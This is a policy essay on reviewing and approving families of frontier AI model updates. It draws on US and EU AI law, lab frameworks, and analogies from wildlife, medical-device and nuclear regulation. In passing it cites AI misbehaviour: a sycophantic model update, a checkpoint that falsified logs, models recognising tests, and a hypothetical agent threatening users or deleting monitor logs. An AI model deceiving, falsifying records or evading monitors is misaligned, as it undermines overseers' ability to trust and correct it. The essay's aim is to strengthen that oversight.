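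There is a reasonable case for this approach, because legislators could not have written a technical definition in 2025 that would still make sense now. The law also requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks and not to make materially false statements about doing so. But this gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because violations of a vague rule are hard to prove. The penalty adds little pressure to comply. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

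OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it publishes to comply with SB 53, has no separate test for when a model is substantially modified. Its most detailed rule on updates applies only to models subject to the EU AI Act. The framework also lists "trigger points" for lighter evaluations, including the release of an updated model and any reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. But OpenAI doesn't commit to running these evaluations, saying only that it "may from time to time conduct" them.

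The reporting requirement is also modest. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A smaller frontier developer need only provide basic information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Such a developer could report the virology fine-tune on time and in full without mentioning pathogens. Neither kind of developer needs the state's permission to release the model.

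New York has adopted similar language. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act requires a transparency report before or when a new or substantially modified frontier model is deployed, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Companies that only build applications on other developers' models are exempt. Anthropic has proposed federal transparency rules under which labs would also update their published documents when they substantially modify a model.

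The phrase would be more useful if a modification counted as substantial whenever it made a claim in the safety case false or left one without current evidence. By that definition, the virology fine-tune is substantial however little compute it used, because the lab's evidence that the model could not help a novice came from a version without that training.

### The European rules

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes fairly close to that definition. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories write a Model Report for each covered model, setting out the risks and why they consider them acceptable. OpenAI says it must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". OpenAI gives three examples: further training that materially changes the model's capabilities,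 new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

The virology fine-tune matches the first example. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is also a better trigger than a company's formal determination, because the grounds need not be a test result. A lab that has trained a model on virology protocols knows what was in the data, and that alone is arguably a reason to check. The Code's timing is also better, because when a deliberate change to a model triggers the update, the company must finish its new assessment before the changed model goes on the market.

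OpenAI also commits to documenting "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold", which is nearly a list of conditions for reopening the safety case. A reviewer asked to approve a family of updates could start by requesting that list and checking whether the lab measures each condition.

For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the Model Report. It considers an update unnecessary in three situations:

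- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update;
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code.

OpenAI's wording of the first exception is too narrow, because an update can change a model's dispositions without changing its capabilities. The sycophantic GPT-4o might well have qualified for this exception. The general duty to update would still have applied, but only if somebody had recognised the problem. The second exception avoids work on a report that will soon be out of date, but the older model may stay in use long after its successor is released.

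The third is the closest to a family approval in any of these rules for frontier models. Broadly, the Code lets a company compare a model with a reference model that has already been assessed. The newer model must score no worse on lighter risk evaluations, and the company must know of no difference between the two models that could be expected to increase the risk. If the lighter evaluations included no virology, the fine-tuned model could meet the first condition. It should still fail the second if the people filling in the comparison knew about the training data.

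The EU AI Act exempts some planned changes from a new conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements). The exemption covers high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system does not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it at the initial assessment and included it in the technical documentation. Change plans for medical devices work similarly. The exemption does not extend to general-purpose models as such, but it is a useful precedent because it covers only changes the provider described beforehand. The lab in the hard case might have described its virology fine-tune in advance, but could hardly have included the dangerous skill, which it didn't expect.

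### Government requests and the rules side by side

The US government's export controls and its request for a limited preview in 2026, described earlier, did not follow any published rule of this kind. These measures kept models from the public, which a transparency report cannot do. But officials were reacting to prominent releases, and they would probably not hear of a small fine-tune to a model already on sale unless the lab told them or something went wrong.

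| Rule | Event | Measure | Deadline | Who decides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2 (replaced) | More training, or accumulated improvements | 4× effective compute, or six months | On reaching either | Anthropic | Comprehensive assessment |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, regular | Time passing | None | Every 3–6 months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk Report |
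| Anthropic, version 3.4, between reports | Stronger public model, or riskier internal one | "Significantly" above models already analysed | On public deployment; 30 days after the finding for internal models | Anthropic | Published analysis of that model |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 (being rewritten from August 2026) | Incremental update | Unexpectedly significant gain in capability | Before deployment | OpenAI | Review of capabilities and safeguards |
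| OpenAI, training guidelines | Starting or continuing frontier reinforcement learning | None | Before the training | Senior leaders, each with a veto | Safety documentation |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Later version of a model | Meaningful new capability or material gain in performance | No fixed interval | Google | Further risk assessment |
| California's SB 53 | Deploying a modified model | "Substantially modified", by the large developer's own test | Before or at deployment | The developer | Transparency report |
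| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Deploying a modified model | "Substantially modified" | Before or at deployment | The developer, at least initially | Transparency report |
| EU Code of Practice | Changed model or use, or serious incident | Basis for accepting the risk "materially undermined" | Before a deliberate change reaches the market | The company | New assessment and updated Model Report |
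| US government requests, 2026 | Release of a particular model | None published | Case by case | Federal officials | Limited or delayed release |

The rules that need no judgement about danger are the old compute and calendar triggers, Anthropic's regular reports and OpenAI's training guidelines. They are the hardest to evade by underestimating an update, but they apply however dangerous the update is, and the calendar-based ones can be months late. The judgement-based rules could catch the virology fine-tune before release, but only if the lab looks for the skill or treats its own training data as a warning. Approval for a family of updates probably needs both kinds of rule, with a small set of tests run on every update and a broader duty to reopen the case when there is reason to doubt it.

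### The dispute over GPT-4.1

Labs and their critics have disagreed about whether a release was important enough to need a safety report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, although its announcement advertised significant improvements over GPT-4o in areas such as coding, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* noted. A company spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate system card.

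OpenAI's position has some merit, because a model weaker than those the company has already assessed may add little risk. Anthropic's current policy uses much the same comparison to decide when a new analysis is due. But without a report, outsiders had little evidence to check whether the model was in fact weaker. A model that is weaker overall can still be strong in a particular skill, as in the virology case.

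SB 53 might not have resolved the argument. Its definition of a frontier model depends on compute, so a company can't avoid it just by choosing another label. But OpenAI has not published the compute used for GPT-4.1, so outsiders could not have worked out whether the law applied.

The model's name was also a poor guide to risk. Critics asked for a safety report on GPT-4.1, which had a new name and a public launch. Later that month, OpenAI updated GPT-4o without changing its name or announcing the update, and then had to withdraw the update.

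## Setting the limits of what one approval covers

The lab and its reviewer have to define the family that an approval covers by features such as what its members can do, how the lab trains them and who may use them, because a model's name doesn't work as a boundary. Wildlife officials have a similar problem when they review a programme before anyone has designed its individual projects. They deal with it largely by deciding which projects will get a second review.

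### Routine actions, frameworks and mixtures of the two

The eCFR defines a programmatic consultation as one that covers an agency's multiple actions "on a program, region, or other basis". An agency can use one for many similar, routine actions, such as replacing culverts across a river basin, or for a plan, policy or regulation that sets the terms for later actions. The Services adopted this definition in the Federal Register's *Revision of Regulations for Interagency Cooperation* (2019), but the practice is older. The regulations already let one request cover several similar actions, provided that the agency still considered the effects of the actions as a whole.

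Two further definitions determine when the Service has to authorise harm. A "framework programmatic action" approves only a framework for later actions, and no animal will be killed or harmed until those actions have gone through their own consultation. For example, a forest plan might mark out where logging may take place but leave each timber sale for later review. A "mixed programmatic action" approves some actions outright and sets only a framework for others. The same forest plan would be mixed if it also let crews maintain the roads without further consultation.

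For a framework, the Service does not have to write an incidental take statement at the programme level, because each later consultation will cover its own project's take. For a mixed programme, it must write one, but only for actions that are reasonably certain to cause take and will get no further consultation. In the forest example, the programme's statement would cover animals killed during road maintenance but not those killed by logging. The Service therefore permits harm at the last review an action will get. This makes sense because the Service can estimate fairly well how many animals routine road work will kill, but knows little about a timber sale that nobody has proposed.

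The same split would work for a model family. If a lab wants to ship routine prompt changes without further review, the approval has to state how much failure those changes may cause. If the lab also wants to add powerful tools later, the approval can describe the review each tool will need and leave the limit on failures to be set in that review.

### Approval one step at a time

Some programmes run for so long that nobody can assess the end at the beginning. Where a statute lets an agency complete an action in steps, the agency can ask the Service for an opinion on the next step, which must include the Service's views on the entire action. The agency may then take that step on five conditions:

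1. The opinion does not conclude that the step would jeopardise a listed species or damage its critical habitat.
2. The agency continues to consult on the entire action and obtains an opinion for each further step.
3. The agency keeps gathering the data that a final opinion on the entire action will need.
4. The step involves no irreversible commitment of resources that would rule out safer alternatives.
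5. There is a reasonable likelihood that the entire action will meet the law's standard.

A long training run could proceed in much the same way, with a review before each stage. The fourth condition would stop a lab from publishing the weights of an early checkpoint, because the lab could never recall them. It might also stop a lab from deleting the previous version before knowing whether customers would need to go back to it.

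The fifth condition is much harder to meet. It requires judging the finished model when only an early checkpoint exists, and labs can't yet reliably predict which traits a training change will strengthen. A reviewer who took the condition seriously would probably approve only short programmes, where the finished model should be similar to the one already tested.

The regulations also let a company request early consultation before it applies for a permit. The company must certify that it has a definite proposal and intends to carry it out. The Service then issues a preliminary opinion, but the take statement in it does not authorise any take. When the company applies for the permit, the Service has 45 days to confirm the opinion or ask for a formal consultation, and it can confirm only if neither the plan nor the information has changed significantly. A lab could similarly seek a preliminary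 opinion on a planned training run. It would learn early whether the reviewer had objections, but it could not release anything until the reviewer had compared the plan with what the lab did.

### Running a programme after approval

In Oregon, the Army Corps of Engineers, which permits construction in American rivers and wetlands, has worked for years under a series of programmatic opinions from the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS). The opinions, known as SLOPES (Standard Local Operating Procedures for Endangered Species), cover routine work such as bank repairs and culverts in rivers with protected salmon. A project qualifies if it meets design criteria, such as limits on when crews may work in the water. The Corps notifies NMFS of each project and its completion, and reports yearly on the whole programme. Yearly limits apply to the programme's total effects, such as the number of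 fish that crews catch while clearing work areas. A project that doesn't meet the criteria needs its own consultation.

The yearly total is the part most worth copying because it limits tolerated failures across the whole family of updates. If each update got its own allowance, a lab that shipped more often would be allowed to cause more harm.

The rules for the National Fire Plan, a programme for managing wildfires, go further. An agency that has signed an agreement with the Service can find that a project is unlikely to harm a species without asking the Service to concur. The agreement must name the staff positions with authority to decide, set the standards they will apply and provide for jointly designed training. It must also explain how the staff will take account of new information and newly listed species. The agency keeps a list of the projects it has cleared, and the Service evaluates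 the arrangement after the first year and periodically after that. The agreement and the monitoring reports are public.

The delegation applies only to findings that a project is unlikely to do harm. Other projects go back to the Service for formal consultation. A lab could give trained staff a similar power to decide that an update is routine, as long as an outside reviewer regularly examined a sample of their decisions.

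Under the fire rules, findings already made remain valid even if the Service suspends part of an agency or ends the agreement. Applying this rule to AI would be a mistake. It does little damage if the crew has already cleared the brush, but a model update keeps running after approval, and the lab can usually still withdraw it. If a reviewer found that a team had been calling risky updates routine, the lab should recheck every update from that team that was still in use.

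### Whether later review can replace a review of the programme

The US Army Corps of Engineers defended its nationwide permits in court by arguing, with some reason, that it need not consult on the whole programme because it had promised to examine every project. These general permits, renewable every five years, cover categories of similar activities that have only minimal effects on the environment. A developer who meets the conditions can usually start work without contacting the Corps.

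In January 2002 the Corps issued four such permits, for utility lines, transport crossings, buildings and farming, without first consulting the Fish and Wildlife Service. Each allowed a project to destroy up to half an acre of wetland or other waters. Two environmental groups sued over the effect on the Florida panther, which numbered 100 or fewer.

The Corps accepted that some of the projects might affect panthers, but said that it would look at each one and consult where necessary. It had a good deal of evidence for this:

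- A general condition prohibited work likely to jeopardise a listed species, and told private developers to notify the Corps and wait if a species might be affected.
- The Corps and the Fish and Wildlife Service had agreed on local procedures, also called SLOPES, with a map of the area where panthers might live.
- A decision key treated a project as harmless if it was, for instance, more than two miles from any recorded panther location and more than one mile from land that panthers could move through.
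- The Corps had withdrawn two of the permits from two particular areas, and from 2004 it required advance notice of any project in the mapped area.

The Corps also pointed out that an assessment of a nationwide permit has to be speculative, because nobody knows where the projects will be. This is a strong argument, since someone reviewing a particular site will know much more about it than someone who tried to imagine it two years earlier.

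In *National Wildlife Federation v. Brownlee*, Judge Robertson (2005) conceded that "The Corps has a point" but ruled against it. The regulations required the agency to consider the effects of its actions as a whole, and separate reviews could allow the piecemeal destruction of panther habitat. Two hundred half-acre projects might each look harmless but together remove 100 acres. Robertson cited an earlier case in which the Bureau of Land Management had submitted individual timber sales for review but not the strategy it used to select the land.

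Robertson also wrote in the ruling that if the Corps' safeguards were as good as it believed, the consultation would take minimal effort and the Fish and Wildlife Service could end it with a short letter. But that decision belonged to the Service. This seems right to me as both policy and law, because an agency with good safeguards loses little by having someone else confirm them.

The nationwide permits also removed the public notice and hearing that individual permits would have provided. The Corps replied that people could ask for information about projects, but Robertson found this inadequate, partly because it shifted the burden of notice onto the public. A family approval has the same side effect, since a new model normally comes with a published report and a covered update might come with nothing. A lab could partly make up for this by publishing a list of the updates it ships under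 the approval.

The ruling did not settle the Corps' practice. In *NWF Legal Victory for Florida Panther Leads to Greater Protections for Salmon* (2012), the National Wildlife Federation, the lead plaintiff, credited the ruling with new protections for salmon, whales and sea turtles. Two years later NMFS (2014) issued a programmatic opinion on 48 existing nationwide permits and two new ones. But the Corps renewed its permits in 2017 without a programme-level consultation, and lost again in *Northern Plains Resource Council v. Army Corps of Engineers* (2020), which concerned the permit for pipelines and other utility lines.

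The Montana court objected that the Corps was relying on developers to make the first decision about whether a project might affect a listed species. It blocked the permit, then narrowed its order to new oil and gas pipelines. In July 2020 the Supreme Court suspended the order during the appeal for every project except the Keystone XL pipeline. That limited the order's effect, but the objection applies directly to AI. If an update gets a review only when the team shipping it reports a possible problem, the review depends on the people with the most reason to think the update is fine.

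Florida took the opposite approach when it applied in 2020 to run its own wetland permitting. It proposed that a single opinion and take statement, issued at the outset, protect all future holders of its permits from liability. The district court called this "something novel" in its ruling, published by FindLaw. Environmental groups argued that the Fish and Wildlife Service had not done the work needed to conclude that the programme would not jeopardise species, and the court agreed. In March 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that result by two votes to one, according to ELR's *Center for Biological Diversity v. Zeldin* (2026), and held that the opinion and take statement must be set aside.

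A lab could leave too much to later review, as the Corps did, or rely too heavily on the first review, as Florida's plan did. Reviewing updates one at a time can miss their combined effect, as with the GPT-4o changes that each looked beneficial individually. But a reviewer who approves a whole family at the start can't sensibly excuse failures that nobody has tried to estimate.

### Limits for a model family

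A family approval could sort updates into those that ship without further review, those that need their own review and those that need a new safety case. The entries below are illustrative.

| Limit | Ships under the approval | Needs its own review | Needs a new safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | No meaningful gain over the approved baseline in any dangerous domain | A gain that stays below the level the safety case assumes | A gain beyond that level |
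| Training method | Data sources and reward signals that the safety case describes | A new reward signal, or data on a hazardous subject | A new base model, or continual learning from users |
| Tools and autonomy | Listed read-only tools, and tasks no longer than those tested | Tools that can send, buy or delete things, or longer tasks | Authority to train or modify other models |
| Safeguards | The same filters and monitors, or additional ones | A replacement for an existing safeguard | Removal of a safeguard that the argument relies on |
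| Users and access | The groups that the safety case covers | A new group of users | Publicly available weights |

If parts of an update fall in different columns, the strictest of those columns applies to the whole update. The virology fine-tune would need its own review because of its training data, even if the lab hadn't noticed the new skill. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o would have needed one because it added a reward signal based on users' ratings. Both reviews would be required even if nobody predicted the harm, which is the main advantage of limiting the training method as well as the capability. The lab should compare every updated model with the approved baseline, so that a series of small changes can't add up to more than the limits allow.

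Under these limits, a reviewer who treated every reward adjustment as a new signal would soon be reviewing nearly every update, because labs adjust rewards often. The safety case could reduce the number of reviews by allowing changes within set ranges, such as a change of up to a tenth in the weight of an existing reward. Nobody knows yet whether a tenth would be a safe range, so the lab would need evidence from its own training runs.

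The limits should apply to use inside the lab too. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that internal use could pose unacceptable risks of misuse or misalignment, and that even storing a powerful model's weights could be too dangerous because they might be stolen. An approval that began at public release would not cover these risks. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying public release without also delaying development and internal use. In the table, the lab's own researchers would therefore count as a group of users, with their own tools and permissions.

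### Expiry dates

An approval also needs to expire on a set date, even if nothing has visibly gone wrong. Nationwide permits last five years, which would be far too long for AI. Six months would be a more reasonable starting point, given how quickly newer models have become better at recognising tests. It is also the longest gap Anthropic allows between Risk Reports.

An approval has to expire on its end date without a further decision. In the panther case, the Corps claimed that it had been consulting on its nationwide permits since June 1997. Robertson noted that this consultation had lasted nearly eight years, although the permits last only five, and that it did not cover the permits issued in 2002. A lab could similarly keep shipping updates under an old approval while its renewal was undecided. If the approval lapses automatically, the lab has a good reason to submit its evidence early,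 but the reviewer must have enough staff to answer in time.

Some of the evidence should expire sooner than the approval. Under the wildlife rules, an agency that hasn't started its assessment within 90 days of receiving a list of local species must check that the list is still accurate. A lab could do the same with its list of known jailbreaks, which may go out of date within weeks.

The approval should also specify what happens to versions already in use. If the approval's expiry only stopped new updates, the last version shipped could stay in service for years with only old evidence to support its safety. Switching it off immediately would disrupt customers who depend on it. A separate, somewhat later end date for existing versions would give the lab time to renew their safety case or move customers to another model.

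### Waiting periods for checkpoints

A limit on what the lab may ship does not guarantee enough time to check that an update is within that limit. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a minimum wait. The lab would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights, and could then use the checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems in more capable models, such as those involving memory, long tasks or many copies working together, take longer to find.

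The lab could keep training the checkpoint's weights in the meantime. annawang considered also blocking the training of the next checkpoint, but rejected the idea because labs would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. A training ban would also let improvements in algorithms pile up, and labs could use them all at once when it ended. If a lab produced a checkpoint every week, a 90-day wait would mean about 13 were waiting at any time. The lab could test them in parallel, but its staff would be working with a model about three months old.

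A model family becomes covered as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Comparing each checkpoint with that model prevents a lab from avoiding the wait through small steps. Suppose the last model to wait scored 100 on some test and a gain of 10 points counts as substantial. Versions scoring 104, 108 and 112 each improve by only four points on the one before, but the third is 12 points above the model that waited, so the family becomes covered. The rule never applies below a minimum level of capability. A lab that wrongly claimed its family was not covered would face a penalty.

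"Substantially more capable" is as ambiguous here as the similar phrase in Anthropic's policy, and might not cover the virology fine-tune. A family approval could avoid this by applying the waiting period to every update that needs its own review, regardless of its general test scores.

### When one checkpoint can stand in for another

The wait could begin with the first checkpoint, the final one or any that is "sufficiently similar / representative" of the version the lab eventually deploys. The third option would save the most time, but it needs a definition of similarity. annawang's preferred wording avoids this problem by tying each wait to the checkpoint's own hash. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, so comparing hashes can show whether two checkpoints are identical but not whether they are similar.

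A possible test could follow the wildlife rules, which let an agency reuse a biological assessment for a very similar project. The agency must certify in writing that the new project has similar impacts on the same species in the same area, that no new species or habitat has been listed or proposed there, and that it has added any relevant new information to the assessment. A lab could likewise certify that two checkpoints came from the same stage of training, with the same data sources, rewards, tools and safeguards. It would also have to confirm that no new hazard had emerged since the earlier tests, and add anything it had learned about the older checkpoint.

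The requirement about the training stage is important. For example, OpenAI's late capabilities checkpoint of o3 could not have represented the deployed model, which, unlike the checkpoint, almost never falsified logs. Even within one stage, the lab would need to run a short set of tests on the new checkpoint before relying on the older one's results.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, describe a looser rule for AI research. A lab could use either models of a certain age or newer ones that are no more capable than the models it had trained by then. This would let a lab put a patched version of an old model to work immediately. But the rule compares only capability, and an update like the sycophantic GPT-4o could pass it with a much worse disposition.

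A hash of the weights also leaves out the system prompt, tools and filters. In *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, Tang (2026) notes that no outsider can currently confirm that the system in use is the one an inspector examined. Tang compares this with operating systems, where reproducible builds give each component its own hash. For a family approval, the lab should file hashes of the whole configuration, so that an auditor could tell if the lab had replaced a monitor without changing the model.

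### The length of the wait and its exceptions

An urgent safety fix can't always wait 10 days. annawang would let the auditor release one named checkpoint early, but only in response to a specific incident, and the body that sets the rules would later confirm or revoke the decision. For example, the auditor could release a patched model that could counter a harmful one already causing damage. The exception is too narrow to cover ordinary product updates.

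Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, supports longer waits. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes speed limits among five principles for legislation, to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving AI. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, report that he proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a new frontier model for its own AI research, and that Anthropic has committed to 14 days. In their forecasting model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

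Gould and Bostock treat this as a weakness, since Amodei hopes that pacing can buy a year or two. For a family approval it is closer to an advantage, because the wait is meant to allow time for testing, and their estimate suggests that a lab could take that time without losing much progress. However, the estimate comes from only one forecasting model, and it covers research inside the lab rather than how a late update affects customers.

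Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, wants the waiting period to be public, so that a lab could not use a model to build its successor until the public had used it for at least 90 days. The GPT-4o episode partly supports this, because public use quickly exposed what OpenAI's tests had missed. But users would be much less likely to notice or report the virology fine-tune's new skill, and some who found it might be the people the safety case was meant to stop. Any update that could add a dangerous capability should therefore have a private waiting period before public release.

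A fixed number of days also doesn't require the checkpoint to meet any standard. annawang mentions that the wait could instead last until the lab meets some condition. A family approval could combine the two, so that an update ships only after the minimum period has passed and the reviewer has the required test results.

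## Checking each update against the approved baseline

Limits on a model family only work if somebody checks each update against them before it ships. US regulators of medical devices and nuclear plants leave much of the similar checking in their industries to companies. Device makers can list planned changes in advance, and nuclear operators can make most changes that meet none of eight criteria.

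### Change plans for medical devices

A company that wants to change a medical device after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised it may have to apply again. This requirement suits hip implants better than software that its maker retrains every few months. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes an alternative for devices that use AI, in which the maker submits a plan for future changes with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make the planned changes without applying again for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

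The plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make. The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, validate and release them, including the results a new version must achieve. The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. The previous version of the guidance had much the same outline, which Vecchione summarised in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*.

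Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, was an early device with a plan for future changes. The software helps medical staff capture usable ultrasound images of the heart. A plan for software like this might, for example, allow its maker to retrain it on scans from more patients, as long as the new version did at least as well on a fixed set of test scans. If the maker also wanted the software to diagnose heart failure, it would need to go back to the FDA.

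An AI lab could write a similar plan for routine retraining. It would have helped somewhat with the virology fine-tune from earlier, even though the lab did not foresee the dangerous skill. A lab that listed "fine-tuning for drug research" as a planned change would have to assess what could go wrong, and a competent assessment would probably cover pathogens. The protocol could then require a pathogen test for every fine-tune of that kind. A change plan is less useful for updates its writers did not anticipate, and AI labs ship many of those.

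### The eight criteria for nuclear plants

Nuclear operators also make too many changes to list them all in advance. They screen about 475 changes per reactor each year, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspector general's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014). Only about five of these go on to a written evaluation against the eight criteria. The NRC's rule, 10 CFR 50.59, therefore lets an operator make a change without prior approval unless the change would meet at least one criterion or require new technical specifications, which are the operating limits in the plant's licence.

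Nuclear operators compare each change with the plant's safety analysis report, the nearest nuclear equivalent of the safety case. The left column below paraphrases the criteria in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, and the right column gives a suggested AI counterpart for each.

| The operator needs approval if the change would... | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| 1. cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already in the report | The model gives a known kind of harmful answer more often |
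| 2. cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions | A misuse monitor misses more cases |
| 3. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an accident already in the report | A successful jailbreak produces more dangerous help |
| 4. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of a safety-equipment malfunction | A missed case does more harm because the model now has powerful tools |
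| 5. create the possibility of a different type of accident | The model can cause a kind of harm that the safety case doesn't discuss |
| 6. create the possibility that safety equipment malfunctions with a different result | A monitor that could only miss misuse can now also delete the logs |
| 7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material | A dangerous-capability score passes its fixed ceiling, or the lab raises the ceiling |
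| 8. depart from the method of evaluation behind the safety analysis | The lab replaces the grader, test set or prompting method that supported the approval |

The first four criteria depend on the meaning of "minimal". When the NRC (1999) issued the current version of the rule, it set a numerical definition for radiation doses. A change may use at most 10% of the margin between the plant's current calculated dose and the regulatory limit, and a lower guideline for the particular accident may restrict it further. For example, if an accident would give operators in the control room a dose of 4 rem and the limit is 5 rem, a change may add only 0.1 rem. A change that raised the dose to 4.5 rem would still be within the limit, but the plant would need NRC approval first.

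Criteria 5 and 6 apply even if the new failure is rare, so a plant can't offset it with improvements elsewhere. But a new cause doesn't always create a new type of accident. Under the NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (2021), an accident is of a different type if it is distinct from those in the plant's safety report, is about as likely and serious as they are, and would need its own analysis. If the report already covers a break in a large pipe, a less severe break in a smaller pipe nearby is not a different type of accident. By the same reasoning, a new jailbreak that gets the same help from a model as an old one falls under criterion 1 or 3. Criterion 5 applies if a coding agent begins threatening its users and the safety case never considered threats.

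### Departures from the approved method

The eighth criterion deserves the most attention from AI labs, because a company can make a change look harmless by measuring it differently. An operator may alter one element of an approved method if the results are essentially the same or more conservative, meaning they err on the side of caution. It may switch to another method only if the NRC has approved that method for the intended application. In 1999, advisers to the NRC worried that this criterion would allow no departure, however small, and suggested permitting "a minimal departure", but the final rule did not adopt those words.

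The strictness seems justified. According to the 1999 notice, an operator that has to change its assumptions or methods to show that an increase is minimal should apply for approval.

AI labs often change their testing methods, usually for good reasons. Suppose human graders judged 2% of the baseline's answers harmful, and a new AI grader judges 1.5% of the update's answers harmful. The update may be safer, or the new grader may be more lenient. To find out, the lab can run the new grader on the baseline too. If the baseline now scores 1.4%, the apparent improvement came from the change of grader. The lab should therefore keep the baseline in working order for as long as the approval lasts, and rerun it whenever the test changes.

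Under the nuclear rule, the operator must also keep a written explanation of why each change didn't need approval, and must send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The written explanation is worth copying, but a lab should report much more often, since two years is four times the six-month approval period suggested earlier. The rule's details may change. In July 2026 the NRC proposed 17 reforms that affect how companies build, modify and run reactors, according to Power Magazine.

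### The steam generators at San Onofre

Screening can go wrong when engineers don't list everything that a change affects. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators, the heat exchangers that use a reactor's heat to make steam, at the two reactors it ran at San Onofre. The new generators were the same height as the old ones but had 9,727 tubes each instead of 9,350, a different tube alloy and other design changes.

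Edison obtained licence amendments for some related technical specifications, but concluded that it did not need one to install the generators. Edison identified three changes in methods of evaluation during its screening. It marked the first seven criteria "N/A" and answered "no" to the eighth.

On January 31, 2012, a tube leaked in one of the newer pair of generators, which had been operating for 11 months. Edison shut the reactor down and estimated that the leak exposed a member of the public to about half a millionth of the yearly radiation limit. But inspectors then found that more than 100 tubes had been rubbing against each other, and eight tubes failed pressure tests. Edison never restarted either reactor and announced their permanent closure in June 2013.

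The Inspector General later compared Edison's screening with the plant's safety report and found that the screening had left out at least 14 changes in methods of evaluation, all in a single section of the report. NRC inspectors had examined the screening in 2009 as one of 35 items and found nothing wrong. The inspector assigned to it was doing roughly his second inspection of this type and recalled spending two or three days on the screening. The Inspector General concluded that there was "no assurance" that the inspectors had been right to agree that Edison didn't need an amendment.

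Edison and NRC inspectors disagreed about how the eighth criterion applied when Edison replaced one stress-analysis program, ANSYS, with another, ABAQUS. Edison treated this as a change to one element of the method and reported that the two programs' results were within 1% of each other. The inspectors decided that Edison had switched methods, so it should have explained whether the NRC had approved ABAQUS for this purpose. They classed the missing explanation as a minor violation because they saw no reasonable likelihood that the switch would have needed approval.

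Southern California Edison (2013) defended its decision by arguing that the rule exists to permit design changes and does not require replacement parts to be identical to the old ones. It also said that it had told the NRC about the differences, and that the NRC's evaluations described the most important of them. Edison attributed the failure to computer modelling by the manufacturer, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which underestimated how severe conditions inside the generators would be.

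The NRC's staff largely agreed with Edison about the cause. Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015), in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, called the screening problems "tangential" to it. Nobody had recognised the design error, so a complete screening would have relied on the same faulty analysis. They concluded that the rule was still adequate because it is meant for determining which changes need NRC approval, and other rules require the operator to verify the design.

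This is a fair defence of the rule, but it leaves open whether a full NRC review would have found the error. A former deputy administrator of the NRC's regional office told the Inspector General that, in hindsight, Edison should have requested an amendment, and that the NRC would not have approved the design. He said this after the tubes had failed, so it is weak evidence about what reviewers would have noticed in 2009. For an AI lab, the practical lesson is that finding that an update fits the family approval is not evidence that the update is safe, so the lab still has to test its safety separately.

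Edison also had a reason to avoid a full review, since a licence amendment can take months or years, as KPBS's *Inspector Faults Regulator On San Onofre Nuclear Plant Review* noted. The environmental group Friends of the Earth complained that Edison had asked bidders for generators that could be installed without an amendment. The NRC's *Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*, issued in 2015, dismissed the group's petition as moot because the plant had closed. But it defended the practice on the grounds that a change designed to meet none of the criteria for requiring an amendment preserves the plant's safety.

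I think the NRC is right about this, as long as the company changes the product and not the measurement. If a lab removes a risky tool from an update to avoid a review, the approval has worked as intended. But if it trains the model on the test questions, the update will pass without being any safer.

### Testing whether an update is worse

When a lab compares an update's failure rate with the baseline's on the same test, it is a mistake to approve the update just because the difference isn't statistically significant. This approach is common, but a small test will usually show no significant difference even if the update is considerably worse, so updates pass more easily when the lab tests less.

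A non-inferiority test, which medical researchers often use to compare a new treatment with an established one, puts the burden of proof on the lab. The lab and its reviewer first choose a margin, the largest increase in failure rate they would tolerate. The test starts from the assumption that the update is worse than the baseline by at least that margin. The update passes only if the results are good enough to reject that assumption.

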